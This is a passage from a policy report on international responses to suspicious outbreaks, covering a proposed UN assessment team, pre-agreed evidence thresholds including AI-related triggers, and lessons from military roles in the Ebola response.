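NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* sets out the best-known proposal for the weeks when an outbreak is suspicious but nobody is ready to accuse anyone. It would place a small permanent team in the UN Secretary-General's office, with a roster of scientists available for visits. In ordinary times, the team would combine WHO disease data with sources such as satellite images and financial transactions so it could recognise abnormal events.

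WHO would normally look at an outbreak first. If it could not tell where the disease had come from, the Secretary-General could ask the new team to establish the facts. The case would go back to WHO if the source turned out to be natural. If the evidence suggested an attack, a government could make a formal allegation, and the UNSGM would then take over. The Secretary-General would decide how to respond to an accident.

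In the imaginary outbreak, this team could start comparing the Lisbon sequence with samples from Dakar and São Paulo in the first week, without any government having to accuse anyone. WHO would not have to ask questions about weapons either.

The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which NTI acknowledges. Sending a team into the field would probably take weeks. If the evidence pointed to an attack and no government was willing to allege one, the inquiry would stop there, as it does now. The team would also have no more right to enter a laboratory than WHO had in Wuhan, and a suspected government might treat the team's arrival as an accusation. Jakob and colleagues agree that the proposal addresses a real gap but think its political, financial and technical feasibility needs more discussion.

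A desk-based team seems worth trying first because it would be cheap and could do useful work with whatever governments chose to send it. NTI thinks the Secretary-General could set it up without a General Assembly vote, provided enough countries supported it. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to make that decision.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

Governments could also save time by deciding beforehand which evidence should trigger which action. Raj Panjabi gives an example in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and daughter in a Cambodian village, and the girl died. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign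 of an emergency, and surveillance data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

That trigger worked well for bird flu in one village, but it might come too late for an engineered virus that appeared in three countries at once. The right threshold depends on the action it triggers. If early action costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* in a serious outbreak, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of a serious outbreak, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*. If starting a vaccine programme cost $2 billion and could prevent losses of $1 trillion, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 500.

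An accusation needs far stronger evidence than a medical response does, because a mistake could lead to sanctions or war. Governments should therefore agree on separate thresholds for medical and security action. Linked cases of an unknown virus in several countries could be enough to start vaccine work and share samples. If two independent laboratories then agreed that someone had altered the virus, WHO, UNODA and the national police forces could meet at once. Neither step would require a finding about who was responsible, which could wait for better evidence.

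Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI. One would be evidence that a person without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that once required expert judgement. Another would be an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. Panjabi contrasts this with the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies in October 2026. The accord largely leaves each company to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

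Some of the responses Panjabi proposes, such as tools for tracing AI designs, would take a long time to build, so they would be of little use if governments began work only after the suspicious order had arrived. Governments may also ignore a trigger. After WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, many countries did little for weeks. A trigger is more likely to work if it automatically releases money or supplies.

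### Soldiers in an epidemic

The most useful precedent for health bodies and armed forces working together is the response to West Africa's Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. In September 2014 the Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. The UN then created UNMEER, its first emergency health mission, to coordinate its agencies, while WHO led the medical work. American troops went to Liberia and British troops to Sierra Leone, under their own governments' command.

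During the Ebola epidemic, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which usually keeps its distance from armies, asked governments for military teams trained in biological emergencies because civilian organisations could not cope alone. Soldiers flew in supplies, set up laboratories, trained health workers and built treatment centres, but they arrived late. The 11 treatment centres that American forces built in Liberia treated only 28 Ebola patients in total, because the epidemic there was already declining when the centres opened.

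MSF did not want soldiers to enforce quarantines, a practice that had just turned deadly in Liberia. In August 2014, the country's army and police sealed off West Point, a crowded slum in the capital, and fired on people who tried to leave. A teenage boy died, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days.

The 2014 mission shows that armies can help with transport and construction if they arrive early and civilians decide what they do. It shows much less about how institutions would handle a suspected attack, because everyone agreed that the epidemic was natural. Doctors never had to share patients with detectives or wait for an intelligence agency to release a sample. In 2015, an independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance advised against setting up a full UN mission for future health emergencies.

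### Why doctors keep their distance

Health workers have good reasons to avoid close ties with security forces. They need patients to tell them where they have been and whom they have met, and patients will say less if they think the police are listening. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Militants cited this when they banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, and gunmen have since killed dozens of vaccinators and their guards. The White House promised in 2014 that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes again.

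In a civil war, armed protection for health teams can itself be dangerous. During the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018, many residents distrusted health teams that travelled with soldiers or police. Attackers set fire to two MSF treatment centres in February 2019, and MSF suspended its work there. Its president said that using force against patients was making people hide from the response. Health workers in the same region need protection again in 2026, so refusing all contact with armed forces is unrealistic.

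Standing agreements could set limits before a crisis. The UN has agreements on the UNSGM with WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the chemical weapons inspectorate. An agreement with INTERPOL was still unfinished in late 2024, and Jakob and colleagues list none with a military organisation. A UN task force met in May 2026 to coordinate preparations among UN departments.

A military agreement could require that soldiers come only when the health ministry asks and provide aircraft, generators and laboratories under civilian direction. Intelligence officers would stay away from patients. Medical staff could divide each suitable sample at the start, keeping one part for diagnosis and sealing the other for investigators. The German Marshall Fund also wants technical experts to take part regularly in diplomatic and security work, and some of them could act as contacts between health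 and security staff.

Many of WHO's members would object to an agreement with NATO itself, and Russia would certainly use it in propaganda. The UN could instead sign the same terms with individual governments, including several outside any Western alliance. If the hypothetical outbreak reached a village in Senegal, people there would probably prefer a Senegalese army doctor to a NATO decontamination team.
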